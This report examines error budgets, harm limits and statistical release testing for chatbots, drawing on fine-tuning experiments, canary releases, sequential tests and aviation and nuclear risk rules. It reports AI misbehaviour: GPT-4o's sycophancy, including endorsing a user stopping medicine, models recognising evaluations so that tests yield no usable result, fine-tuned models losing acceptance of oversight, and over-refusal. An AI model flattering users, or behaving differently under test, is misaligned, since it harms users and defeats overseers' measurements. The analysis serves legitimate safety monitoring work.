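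He then trained copies of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because even harmless training can change a model. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone.

The main experiments measured self-interest (whether a model turns down access or resources it doesn't need), acceptance of human oversight, and refusal of harmful requests. With 30 self-interest questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 points when the model nearly always answered well, and of 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. With 35 harmful requests, he could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. A test of that size would detect a rise in sycophancy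 in relationship advice from 25% to 40%, but could not detect a rise in a harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' own answers, so Kaplan concludes that more questions would help more than a better judge.

An overall score can hide a large change. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behavior, including sycophancy, the copy of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall than before, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan repeated the measurement with new questions, the drop in self-interest was 12 points, still far outside the noise. A company with a single budget for "behavior" would have released this model, so companies need a separate limit for each kind of behavior they care about.

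Kaplan's most surprising result is that Qwen's measured behavior depended on whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering. When three-quarters of its training answers were harmful, its self-interest score with reasoning on was only 1.2 points lower than that of the copy trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower and gave harmful answers to 42% of medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on. Readings of the model's internal activity agreed with the results for reasoning off.

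The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions, since its written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning first, or that reasoning gives its original safety training a chance to take effect. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning removed roughly four-fifths of the drift. It is unknown whether larger models behave the same way.

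The definition of a release should therefore include the reasoning setting. Operators shorten reasoning to save money, and a model that passed its tests with long reasoning might then fail them even though its weights haven't changed. GPT-5 launched with a router that sends some questions to a fast model and others to one that reasons first, and OpenAI keeps training the router on user behavior. An error budget for such a service would need measurements in each mode.

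Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel out, but the null test compares a model with itself, so it can't establish that the judge makes the same mistakes on a model that has changed. His judge mislabeled some replies that misunderstood the question. When he set such replies aside, the main findings held, but three marginal results disappeared. A company using this method should have people recheck the judge on both the old and new models' replies.

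### Models that recognize a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but almost 100% of traditional test material. That material was mostly artificial tasks such as coding benchmarks, so the gap may be smaller for tests written to resemble ordinary chat.

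A model that recognizes a test doesn't always change its behavior. Kaplan's judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 for resembling a test, yet the most test-like questions showed the same amount of drift as the others. In one experiment, the model mentioned being tested in 75% of its reasoning, and its answers to the self-interest questions didn't change. But Kaplan studied drift caused by training on bad advice, and did not test a model that deliberately behaves better when it suspects a test.

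Replaying real conversations is a partial defense, and outsiders can do it too. When OpenAI repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. At that accuracy, an outside auditor could still notice a large increase in misbehavior without private data.

A test may yield no usable number. Kaplan cites a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. A release rule that specifies only a threshold does not cover this case. The company would have to decide beforehand to treat a missing measurement as a failed one. Otherwise, the missing result could allow the launch to go ahead.

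## Should any amount of harmful output be allowed for?

A company that has agreed on a definition of harmful output and has a judge it trusts still has to choose a limit. If it sets any limit above zero, it is putting in writing that it plans for some harmful replies. Few people object when a team plans for 1,000 failed requests, but a plan for 1,000 replies that encourage self-harm needs a better defense than the one reliability engineers give for downtime.

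### Why reliability engineers reject 100%

Google argues against a 100% reliability target because the last improvements cost the most and users can't notice them. Its engineers put the usual error rate of internet providers at 0.01% to 1%, so users can't tell the errors of a service that fails less often than that from their provider's. In the engineers' example, a service earns $1 million and every request has the same value. Raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% adds $900, so the team should do it only if it costs less than that.

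The target is therefore both a minimum and a maximum, because a team that far exceeds it has missed chances to add features. Google wants developers to spend the budget on faster releases and no longer regards an outage as "bad". The Chief I/O's *Learn How to Apply SRE Outside of Engineering with Dave Rensin* reproduces a talk by Rensin, who led a Google team that taught the method to customers. He calls perfection the wrong goal for everything and says he has yet to find an exception.

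The cost part of the argument also applies to harm. A company that wants to remove the last few harmful replies must pay for more testing and reviewers, and tighten its filters until they also block harmless requests.

The argument that users won't notice rare failures among all the others doesn't carry over to harmful output. A user whose page fails to load tries again, but a person who stops taking a medicine because a chatbot approved suffers the consequences however unreliable everything else is. The closest equivalent to those other failures would be the bad advice people already get from friends and websites. Comparing a chatbot with that advice helps to decide whether it does more good than harm overall, but doesn't make the harm less noticeable to the person who suffers it.

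The $900 calculation has a different problem when applied to harmful replies, because the company saves the cost of the improvement while the user bears most of the loss. With failed requests, a company that skips the improvement loses the revenue itself, so it has a reason to calculate the amount correctly.

Google's engineers limit the argument themselves. In an app that stores contacts, they would fix missing profile pictures quickly, but if the app showed one user's private contacts to another, they would consider it right to take the whole service down. The team would deliberately use up its error budget on downtime to stop a worse kind of failure.

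### A small percentage of a large number

The expected number of harmful replies is the failure rate multiplied by the number of replies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation to show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected incidents once many people use them.

At a billion replies a day, an objective of 99.99% permits 100,000 bad replies a day, or 36.5 million a year. An objective of 99.9999% permits 1,000 a day, and one a day would require a failure rate of one in a billion. OpenAI's method of simulating a release cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so at that volume it could miss a harm that occurs almost 5,000 times a day.

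Someone who sends 20 messages a day sends 7,300 a year. If each reply has a 0.01% chance of being bad, that person has about a 52% chance of receiving at least one bad reply that year.

### Objections to an allowance

An error budget adds failures together, which makes sense only if they are roughly interchangeable. Google acknowledges that a failed sign-up matters more than a failed background check for new mail, but considers the overall success rate a reasonable approximation. The approximation fails when people are harmed, because good answers to 9,999 users do not help the one who got a harmful reply.

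A total can also hide which users are harmed. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's traffic is in a language it handles badly, and 1% of its replies in that language are harmful. Those harmful replies alone amount to 0.01% of all traffic, so the company could still meet a 99.99% objective. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) advises platforms to ask the suppliers of their safety systems for error rates by language and dialect instead of averages, and a harm budget needs the same breakdown.

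Another objection is that harmful replies vary in severity, from a crude joke to instructions for suicide. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, marks each reply only as violating its standard or not, though its designers are considering a graded scale. A definition of failure can also be too broad. The broadest of the three in the stress-testing study counts gibberish as well as harmful output, and 6.10% of the replies from GPT-OSS, an open model, were gibberish. A company that based its budget on that definition could cut its failure count sharply by reducing gibberish, without preventing any harm.

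The hardest objection to answer with a better metric is that an official allowance makes harm look approved. Staff may stop investigating harmful replies while the total is under the limit. Google's advice to use up the budget would make this worse, because a company would see a month with few harmful replies as room for a riskier release.

### The choice between a stated and an unstated limit

The main argument for allowing some is that every model that answers questions has some rate of harmful output, whether or not anyone writes it down. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight openly available models on hazardous prompts without trying to get around their safeguards, and 11.08% of the replies were unsafe. Ordinary users seldom ask such things, so the rate in normal use would be much lower, but not zero. *AILuminate* gives its top grade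 to systems with at most 0.1% violating replies, and no system it had tested by early 2025 met that standard. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", so a company could reach zero by withdrawing its chatbot.

A company that launches a model has therefore accepted some rate of harm. If it states a limit, outsiders can criticize the number and check whether the company kept to it. Otherwise, the people who want the launch decide case by case, as they did in April 2025. This is a good argument for stating a limit, but it doesn't justify any particular number or address the worry that staff will treat the limit as permission.

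British safety regulators have dealt with that worry for decades. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which explains how much nuclear risk it would tolerate and why. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is, while tolerating it means living with it for some benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. HSE refuses some risks outright and considers others too small to need more precautions. Operators must reduce everything in between as far as is reasonably practicable.

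A harm limit can work the same way, as a ceiling that the company must stay under and keep lowering. Unused allowance would not entitle anyone to a riskier release. Under Google's error budget, developers are supposed to use what they have left, but both approaches include measurement, agreement in advance and a consequence for exceeding the limit.

### Tolerable risk in other industries

According to the safety consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries generally set the maximum risk of death for one person in a year at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and treat 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Above the maximum, a company must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Because these limits apply to each individual, a plant cannot offset a high risk to its neighbors with a low risk to everyone else,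 which partly answers the objection about interchangeable people.

In aviation, the more severe a failure is, the rarer it must be. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failures into five classes, from those with no effect on safety to catastrophic ones that kill several people. According to the Wikipedia article *AC 25.1309-1*, major failures must occur less than once per 100,000 flight hours, and catastrophic ones less than once per billion.

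In the FAA's strictest category, engineers must not expect the failure to occur during the whole operating life of all airplanes of that type. If a type flew 100 million hours in total, a failure condition with a probability of 1 in a billion per flight hour would be expected 0.1 times. A chatbot company could set a limit the same way, by dividing the number of severe events it would tolerate in a year by the number of replies it expects to send that year.

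Regulators also limit how much they rely on the numbers. The FAA introduced them in 1982 to supplement engineering judgment, and its guidance still says they do not replace it. Medical device regulation provides weaker support for a numerical limit. According to Rensin's 2018 talk *Building Successful SRE in Large Enterprises*, regulators understand that zero errors is unreasonable, but the US Food and Drug Administration sets no target and instead asks manufacturers for a systematic way to find and reduce risks.

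A more serious problem with the comparison is who sets the limit. HSE invited public comment on its nuclear document and published the replies, on the principle that the people who bear a risk should judge it along with experts. A chatbot company that writes its own harm budget sets the limit on risks to its users.

### Bajaj's failure budget

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, August 2026), a paper by one independent researcher, proposes numbers for AI systems. Its main idea is that a system is "evaluation-blind" when it is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, and no part of the system checked its answers against the airline's policy.

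Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and found that 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no alarm went off and someone discovered the fault through an audit, a review or a complaint. The sample comes largely from court records, regulators' files and news reports, so the share among all failures could be quite different. OpenAI's April 2025 release fits the pattern, and it also fits the milder kind of blindness that Bajaj calls incidental, in which a suitable test was possible but nobody had put it in place.

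The failure budget is a limit on weighted failures per 1,000 requests, set by the risk class of the model's use. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The last column, calculated from Bajaj's weights, shows how many critical failures the budget would allow if there were no failures of other severities.

| Risk class | Examples | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Critical failures that fit in 100,000 requests |
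|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 | 33 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 | 166 |
| Internal productivity | Document summaries, internal search | 20 | 666 |
| Experimental | Prototypes, research assistants | 100 | 3,333 |

Bajaj recommends that legal, compliance, product and engineering staff assign the class together, before anyone chooses a model. This is sensible because it makes them discuss the consequences of failure before they have a launch to defend.

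The limits have little support. Bajaj says they reflect practice in regulated industries and that the strictest, 0.1%, is consistent with the Basel rules on banks' use of models, but the reference for the Basel claim is DORA, an EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. Bajaj justifies the experimental class by saying its failures harm no outsiders, but doesn't explain how the limits of 5 and 20 were derived. All the limits are above zero, so a medical triage system could make 33 critical errors in 100,000 requests and stay within budget.

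Bajaj's weights also vary little with severity. Six low-severity failures count as much as one critical failure, so a system could offset a life-threatening error by making six fewer trivial ones. The FAA, by contrast, requires catastrophic failures to be 10,000 times rarer than major ones.

The worked example contains a mistake. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests and has one critical and one high-severity failure, which together count as 5 weighted failures. That is 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the budget, which would count as "healthy". Bajaj's table gives 50% and "warning". The budget also counts only observed failures. If half of all failures went unobserved, a company that appeared to have used 60% of its budget would have used 120%.

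### Events that should trigger action on their own

Some failures are so severe that no weight seems high enough. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) divides failures by whether anyone can put a defensible price on them. A company can price a mistaken refund and weigh it against the system's benefits, but it can't defensibly price a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data. For such harms, *RADE* sets a maximum probability that no amount of benefit can offset, treating the harm as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade".

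The maximum can still be above zero, and they give no figures for it. Choosing it means trading off harm against usefulness. The advantage is that the company makes this trade once, before it knows how much a particular release would earn.

A single event can also be worth acting on because it may be evidence of a fault. If a chatbot shows one user another user's conversation, the code that keeps users apart has probably failed and will fail again, so one confirmed case is enough to justify a search for the cause. By contrast, if sycophancy occurs in 9% of conversations, the company learns nothing new from one more flattering reply.

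An error budget suits a behavior when each instance does limited, repairable damage and the behavior is common enough that only its rate is informative. Ordinary flattery, small factual errors and needless refusals mostly fit these conditions. A single confirmed event should trigger action when the harm is severe and hard to undo, or when the event suggests a fault that will recur. Examples include leaking private data, encouraging a suicidal user, producing sexual content about children and taking an irreversible action without permission.

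Companies have to decide which failures an error budget allows based on their consequences, because the same behavior can do little harm in one case and serious harm in another. In April 2025, GPT-4o praised a silly business idea and, according to one user, supported a decision to stop taking medicine. Both replies were sycophantic, but an error budget should allow for only the first kind.

A team can commit to acting on a single harmful output without promising that none will ever occur. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely, and to ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. For a chatbot, this means putting a second safeguard behind the model. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a support assistant that can draft a message about a refund but cannot issue the refund without a separate check.

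The required action also has to suit the scale of the service. At a billion replies a day, a harm that occurs once in 100 million replies happens ten times a day. If every confirmed case forced a rollback, the company would roll back constantly, often to a version with the same fault. A more workable rule would have staff investigate each case immediately and try the same prompt on the previous version. They should roll back the new version if it alone gives the harmful reply. If both versions give it, a rollback would not help, and the company has to add a safeguard or switch off the feature.

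## How much traffic does it take to detect a bad release?

To detect a rise in flattering replies or needless refusals after a release, a company must grade enough replies from both the old and new versions to rule out chance. The number depends mostly on how rare the fault is. A few hundred replies can reveal a large rise in a common fault, but detecting a rise in a harm that occurs once in a million replies takes tens of millions.

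### How a canary release works

Web companies make this comparison with a canary release, sending a small share of traffic to the new version before everyone gets it. *Canarying Releases*, another chapter of Google's workbook, gives the example of a release that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, so it uses up the error budget one-twentieth as fast as a full release would.

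Engineers set up two groups that run at the same time, a canary group on the new version and a control group on the old one. Google considers the simpler method, comparing this week with last week, risky because people use a service differently on weekdays and weekends. In Google's chapter, the control is the rest of the service. Kayenta, a tool that Google and Netflix released in 2018, instead starts a fresh copy of the old version beside the canary. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that this limits differences caused only by one server having just started. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide from Spinnaker, the release software that runs Kayenta, recommends the same start time, size and type of traffic for both groups.

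A company testing a chatbot should randomly assign users, rather than servers, to the canary and control groups and keep each user in one group. Otherwise, a conversation that began with a flattering canary might continue with the control, which would pick up the flattering tone and look worse than it is.

The engineers then choose which metrics to compare. Google recommends perhaps a dozen at most, chosen for how well they indicate problems users would notice. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 was in effect a canary comparison that measured ratings and return visits but not flattery.

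Next they need a rule for passing or failing the canary. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta compares the two groups on each metric with the Mann-Whitney test, which doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution, and flags a metric only if the test finds a difference at 98% confidence. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Spinnaker suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and failing the canary immediately if it scores below 75. A failure triggers a rollback, and the operator can have people decide when the score falls between the two marks.

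If the canary passes, the company widens the release in stages. Google keeps the first stage small and checks it for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then uses later stages for metrics that need more data. A chatbot company could look for individual severe events in the first stage and measure how often the model flatters users in the second.

The method is routine for ordinary software. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's internal system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. According to Google Cloud, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, though this is a customer's estimate on a vendor's page.

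Kayenta passes a metric unless the data show that it got worse, which would cause trouble with model behavior. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rose by 23% when the operator had allowed 20%, and the canary still passed because the readings varied too much. This is uncommon for servers because they produce so many readings. But when a behavioral fault is rare, a small canary would pass almost any release, so a pass is informative only if the canary was large enough to reveal the regression the company cares about.

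### How many replies a comparison needs

To calculate the size, the company first chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, conventionally 5%. Power is the chance of noticing a real regression of a given size, conventionally 80%. If *p₁* is the old version's rate of bad replies and *p₂* is the higher rate the company wants to detect, then

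replies per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025, or about 7,700 replies per group.

| Old rate of bad replies | Rate to detect | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 13.5% | about 770 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
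| 0.1% | 0.15% | about 78,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | about 23.5 million |

The first three rows are for a 50% rise in the fault rate. Each time the fault becomes about ten times rarer, the company needs about ten times as many replies to detect that rise. The last row is for a doubling. Detecting a 50% rise at that rarity would take about 78 million replies per group.

The largest chatbots usually have enough traffic to detect a bad release. At a billion replies a day, a 1% canary produces 10 million a day, enough to detect the increase in the third row in about 11 minutes and the one in the last row in under two and a half days. For the last row, the company would also have to grade 47 million replies. A smaller company with 10,000 replies a day and a 10% canary would need about eight days to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, eleven weeks for 0.1% to 0.15%, and more than 60 years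 for the last row.

These figures are for a judge that makes no mistakes, so they are too low in practice. If the judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.15% takes about 870,000 replies per group instead of 78,000.

The formula also assumes that replies are independent, but replies to the same user tend to be good or bad together. If the sample includes 20 replies to each user, and any two replies to the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many replies, or about 22,000 per group in the 1% example. Grading one random reply per user avoids the problem if there are enough users.

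A company can expose fewer people to the new version by grading more replies from the old one. With a very large control group, the canary in the 1% example needs about 4,600 replies instead of 7,700. The additional control users face no added risk because they would have used the old version anyway.

If the canary produces no bad replies, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. After *n* replies without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. This follows from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A model that passes 1,000 test prompts without a harmful reply could therefore still fail on about 0.3% of such prompts, and a company that wants to show a rate below one in a million needs about three million replies without a failure.

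### Why checking a dashboard every day causes false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the company decides the sample size in advance and tests once. Staff who have just released a model will look at the results every day and want to stop as soon as something looks wrong. If the two versions are equally good and the staff test after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With twenty checks it is about 25%, and if they kept checking indefinitely, a false alarm would be certain.

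Netflix developers ran Kayenta's tests several times during a canary to catch regressions early, although the tests are valid only for a single use (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022, *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*). Waiting until the planned sample is complete would avoid this problem, but it would leave users with a very bad release for the whole period.

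Retrying a failed release makes it more likely that a bad one gets through. If a canary catches a certain regression 80% of the time, a team that submits the same bad release three times has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8³). Google's system learned what was normal for each service from past changes, and Davidovič and Beyer warn that it eventually stops flagging a dangerous change if a user keeps retrying it. A release policy should require a team to either fix something before retrying or combine the new data with the data from earlier attempts.

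### Tests that allow constant checking

A sequential test limits the false-alarm rate no matter how often the company checks the results. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score.

Suppose the limit on bad replies is 0.1% and the company wants to know quickly if the true rate is 0.2%. The score starts at 1. After grading each reply, the company multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 0.2% rate divided by its probability at a 0.1% rate. A bad reply is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the score. A good reply multiplies the score by 0.998 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.999. The company raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

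Five bad replies within the first 470 would trigger the alarm. Each bad reply doubles the score, so five multiply it by 32, and the good replies would not yet have pulled it below the alarm threshold of 20. If bad replies are more spread out, the good ones cancel them out, with about 690 good replies needed for each bad one.

If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, each reply multiplies the score by an average of 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998 ÷ 0.999) = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts such a game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the company checks after every reply indefinitely.

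If the true rate is 0.2%, the natural logarithm of the score grows by about 0.00039 per reply on average, so we can estimate that the score reaches 20 after about 7,700 replies. The actual average is somewhat higher because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. By then the canary has produced about 15 bad replies, about 8 more than a release at the limit would have.

The test takes much longer to detect a regression smaller than the one it was designed for. If the true rate is 0.15%, detection takes about 75,000 replies on average. Below about 0.144%, the score tends to fall, so the test will probably never detect a release that exceeds the limit by a third. The company therefore has to decide in advance which rate it will tolerate and which rate is bad enough to matter.

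Comparing the canary with a fixed limit can also mislead if users start asking harder questions that week. The company can instead look only at bad replies and track how many come from the canary and how many from the control group. Harder questions affect both groups and leave this split unchanged. If the groups are equal in size and the versions equally good, each bad reply is equally likely to come from either group. If the new version's rate of bad replies is 50% higher, 60% of them will come from the canary. The company multiplies the score by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for each bad canary reply and by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for each bad control reply, and again raises an alarm at 20. When the rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, this takes about 150 bad replies on average, or about 6,000 replies per group.

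An ordinary p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing has changed, and checking it repeatedly makes it invalid. Johari and colleagues proposed an always-valid p-value for online experiments, which can be checked at any time. In the running-score example, it is 1 divided by the highest score so far, so a highest score of 20 gives 0.05. Their method averages the score over many possible sizes of change, so the company doesn't have to guess one. An e-process generalizes the running score. It never goes below zero, and if nothing is wrong, its average is at most 1 whenever the company stops.

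Lindon and colleagues extended the approach at Netflix to compare whole distributions, because a release can make a metric worse for some users without changing its average. One of the company's main metrics is the delay between pressing play and a title starting. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged while more users wait a very long time. A chatbot company that scores replies from 1 to 5 has the same problem, because slightly better ordinary replies can offset a growing number of terrible ones in the average.

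They also added a rule for stopping when the release is fine, because without one a sequential test of a good release would usually run forever. Their test ends once the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, and this rule also sets a maximum sample size. As in the certification test of Feng and colleagues, a release passes only if there is evidence that it is acceptable.

*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) applies a sequential test to a streaming company's canary data and shows that adjusting for other information about the devices lets the test finish sooner. A chatbot company could similarly adjust for how often each user received flattering replies before the update.

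### Watching for a change after launch

The running score takes longer to trigger an alarm if the service has been healthy for a long time. Over 50,000 replies at the permitted rate of 0.1%, the score typically falls to about two ten-millionths. If the rate then doubles, the alarm takes about 47,000 more replies instead of 7,700.

Change-point detection, which dates to the statistician E. S. Page's work in 1954, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The company can no longer be confident that a false alarm will never happen, but it can choose how often to expect one. If it sets the alarm at a score of one million, false alarms will be at least a million replies apart on average, and it will detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% within roughly 36,000 replies.

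Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor deployed language models this way. The monitored score could measure refusals, invented facts or human corrections. After an alarm, the company might audit the system, return to a fallback or suspend one feature, and should stop relying on accuracy estimates from before the change. Xie presents no experiments but points out that replies depend on earlier ones. This is a serious problem for the running score because the 5% guarantee requires each reply's chance of being bad to stay at or below the limit given everything before it, and a conversation that has already gone wrong breaks that condition.

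*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests a sequential method on language models, but to monitor single tasks rather than releases. As an AI agent works through a task, another model scores each step. After every step, the method estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and it flags the run if that ratio gets too high. If the ratios were exact, flagging at 20 would give a 5% false-alarm rate. The method estimates them from a few hundred labeled runs, so it instead sets the threshold using the highest ratios that successful runs reached. Across six datasets and three agents, this controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives tested. On one dataset, stopping flagged runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

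A company could use the same procedure to set an alarm threshold from its own past releases, but it would need at least 59 healthy releases to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. At OpenAI's pace of about five major GPT-4o updates a year, collecting that many would take more than a decade. Companies will therefore have to base their release thresholds on statistics on individual replies.

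### Tests that customers run

Businesses that build products on another company's model have less information, because the provider can change the model without telling them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down what their product requires of the model, test each type of risk separately, and refuse an update that fails. Its example for a coding assistant requires more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to follow the specified format, and no code to violate security rules.

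One study manually tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, while tasks that required structured output changed more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the study interpreted as a sign of an unannounced change by the provider.

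The test was too small to confirm that a release meets the requirement of zero security violations. The same prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, and a prompt that passes five times out of five could still fail up to 45% of the time. Even if all 25 prompts passed five times, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 2.4% by the rule of three. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs would be enough.

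Small tests can still detect large changes. Research cited by Chishti and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. By the sample-size formula, about 15 prompts per version would be enough to detect a drop that large. A customer with limited time is therefore better off testing the functions where a sudden break would do the most harm than trying to measure slow drift.

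Customers can also check whether a model has changed without deciding whether it is worse. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features such as word count, emotional tone and how predictable the text was. Using samples of 22,000 texts, they tested whether they could detect when a few percent of the texts came from a different model. They detected differences of four and five percentage points in the mixture but missed differences of one point. Two of the four detections would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the six pairs of samples compared.

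If a provider sends a random 1% of requests to a new version, customers using this method probably won't detect the change. The method also can't distinguish an improvement from a regression, so a customer would use it to decide when to run more specific tests.

### Checking many behaviors at once

Each additional metric adds another chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent metrics at 5% significance, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of metrics, which here gives about 0.42% for each. The company then needs about 75% more replies to keep 80% power, so detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 13,600 replies per group. In the sequential test, the alarm threshold for each metric rises from 20 to 240.

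Release systems combine checks in different ways. In Google's internal system, one failed check fails the whole release, which catches more faults but also stops more good releases. Kayenta averages the results, so a canary with 20 equally weighted metrics still scores 95 and passes when one of them gets clearly worse. If that metric were sycophancy, Kayenta could approve a release like the April 2025 one. Spinnaker lets operators mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough failure on it sets the whole score to zero. Spinnaker's documentation recommends doing this for the most important metrics.

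Missing data also needs a rule. Kayenta fails a canary if half or more of its metrics have no data, but it can also count missing values as zeros. That makes sense for a log that records only errors. For a behavioral metric, it would make a release look perfect if the judge crashed.

Abbas and colleagues propose a simpler signal for inspection, the share of test requests on which the old and new versions take a different kind of action, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. This signal would show that a model has started to refuse more, but it would miss sycophancy because an honest answer and a flattering one both count as answers.

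### Users and effects that the canary misses

A canary's results may not hold for users unlike those in it. OpenAI promised after April 2025 to try some updates on volunteers, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts and may ask for less personal advice than other users. Assigning users at random makes the canary representative overall, but it may still include too few replies from small groups. If a language makes up 1% of traffic, a canary of 7,700 replies contains about 77 in that language. To test that language as thoroughly as overall traffic, the company would need about 770,000 canary replies.

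A company could check a separate limit for each group by giving the new version to a larger share of users in smaller groups, but those users would bear more of the risk of a bad release. It can avoid some of this added risk by running the new model on their recent conversations before launch.

Time also limits what a canary can detect. Spinnaker suggests starting with a three-hour canary, which is long enough for a crash to appear but may be too short to include a return visit. Google notes that a team releasing every day can't run each canary for a week, and strongly advises against overlapping canaries because they may distort each other's results. For data-processing systems, Google says a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. For a chatbot that people return to for advice, that could be several weeks of conversations.

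A company can extend the comparison by keeping a small random group on the old version after everyone else has moved. Holding back 1% of users for a month could show whether people who liked the flattery in the first week still rated it highly in the fourth. Major personality updates about ten weeks apart, as at OpenAI, leave time for this, but the company would have to run two versions and make any other changes, such as new system prompts, to both. It would also have to do more than grade single replies, because a harm that builds up over weeks may not affect the grade of any one reply.

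## What if safety, over-refusal and engagement pull apart?

A company can meet a limit on harmful replies by making its model refuse more requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that a model that refused everything would be perfectly harmless but useless. Over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request or diluting the answer, therefore needs its own limit. Companies also track engagement, meaning how much people like a chatbot and how often they return to it, and engagement can rise while safety gets worse.

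### The trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals

Suppose a company screens requests with a filter that gives each one a risk score and blocks any request that scores above a cutoff. If the company lowers the cutoff, the filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Each cutoff produces two error rates, the share of harmful requests allowed and the share of harmless requests blocked, and a graph of these pairs for all cutoffs is the trade-off curve.

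In a hypothetical million requests to a chatbot, 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. At a loose setting, the chatbot answers 400 of the harmful requests and refuses about 5,000 (0.5%) of the harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it answers 200 harmful requests and refuses about 9,000 (0.9%) of the harmless ones. The stricter setting prevents 200 harmful answers but adds about 4,000 refusals of harmless requests, or about 20 for each harmful answer prevented.

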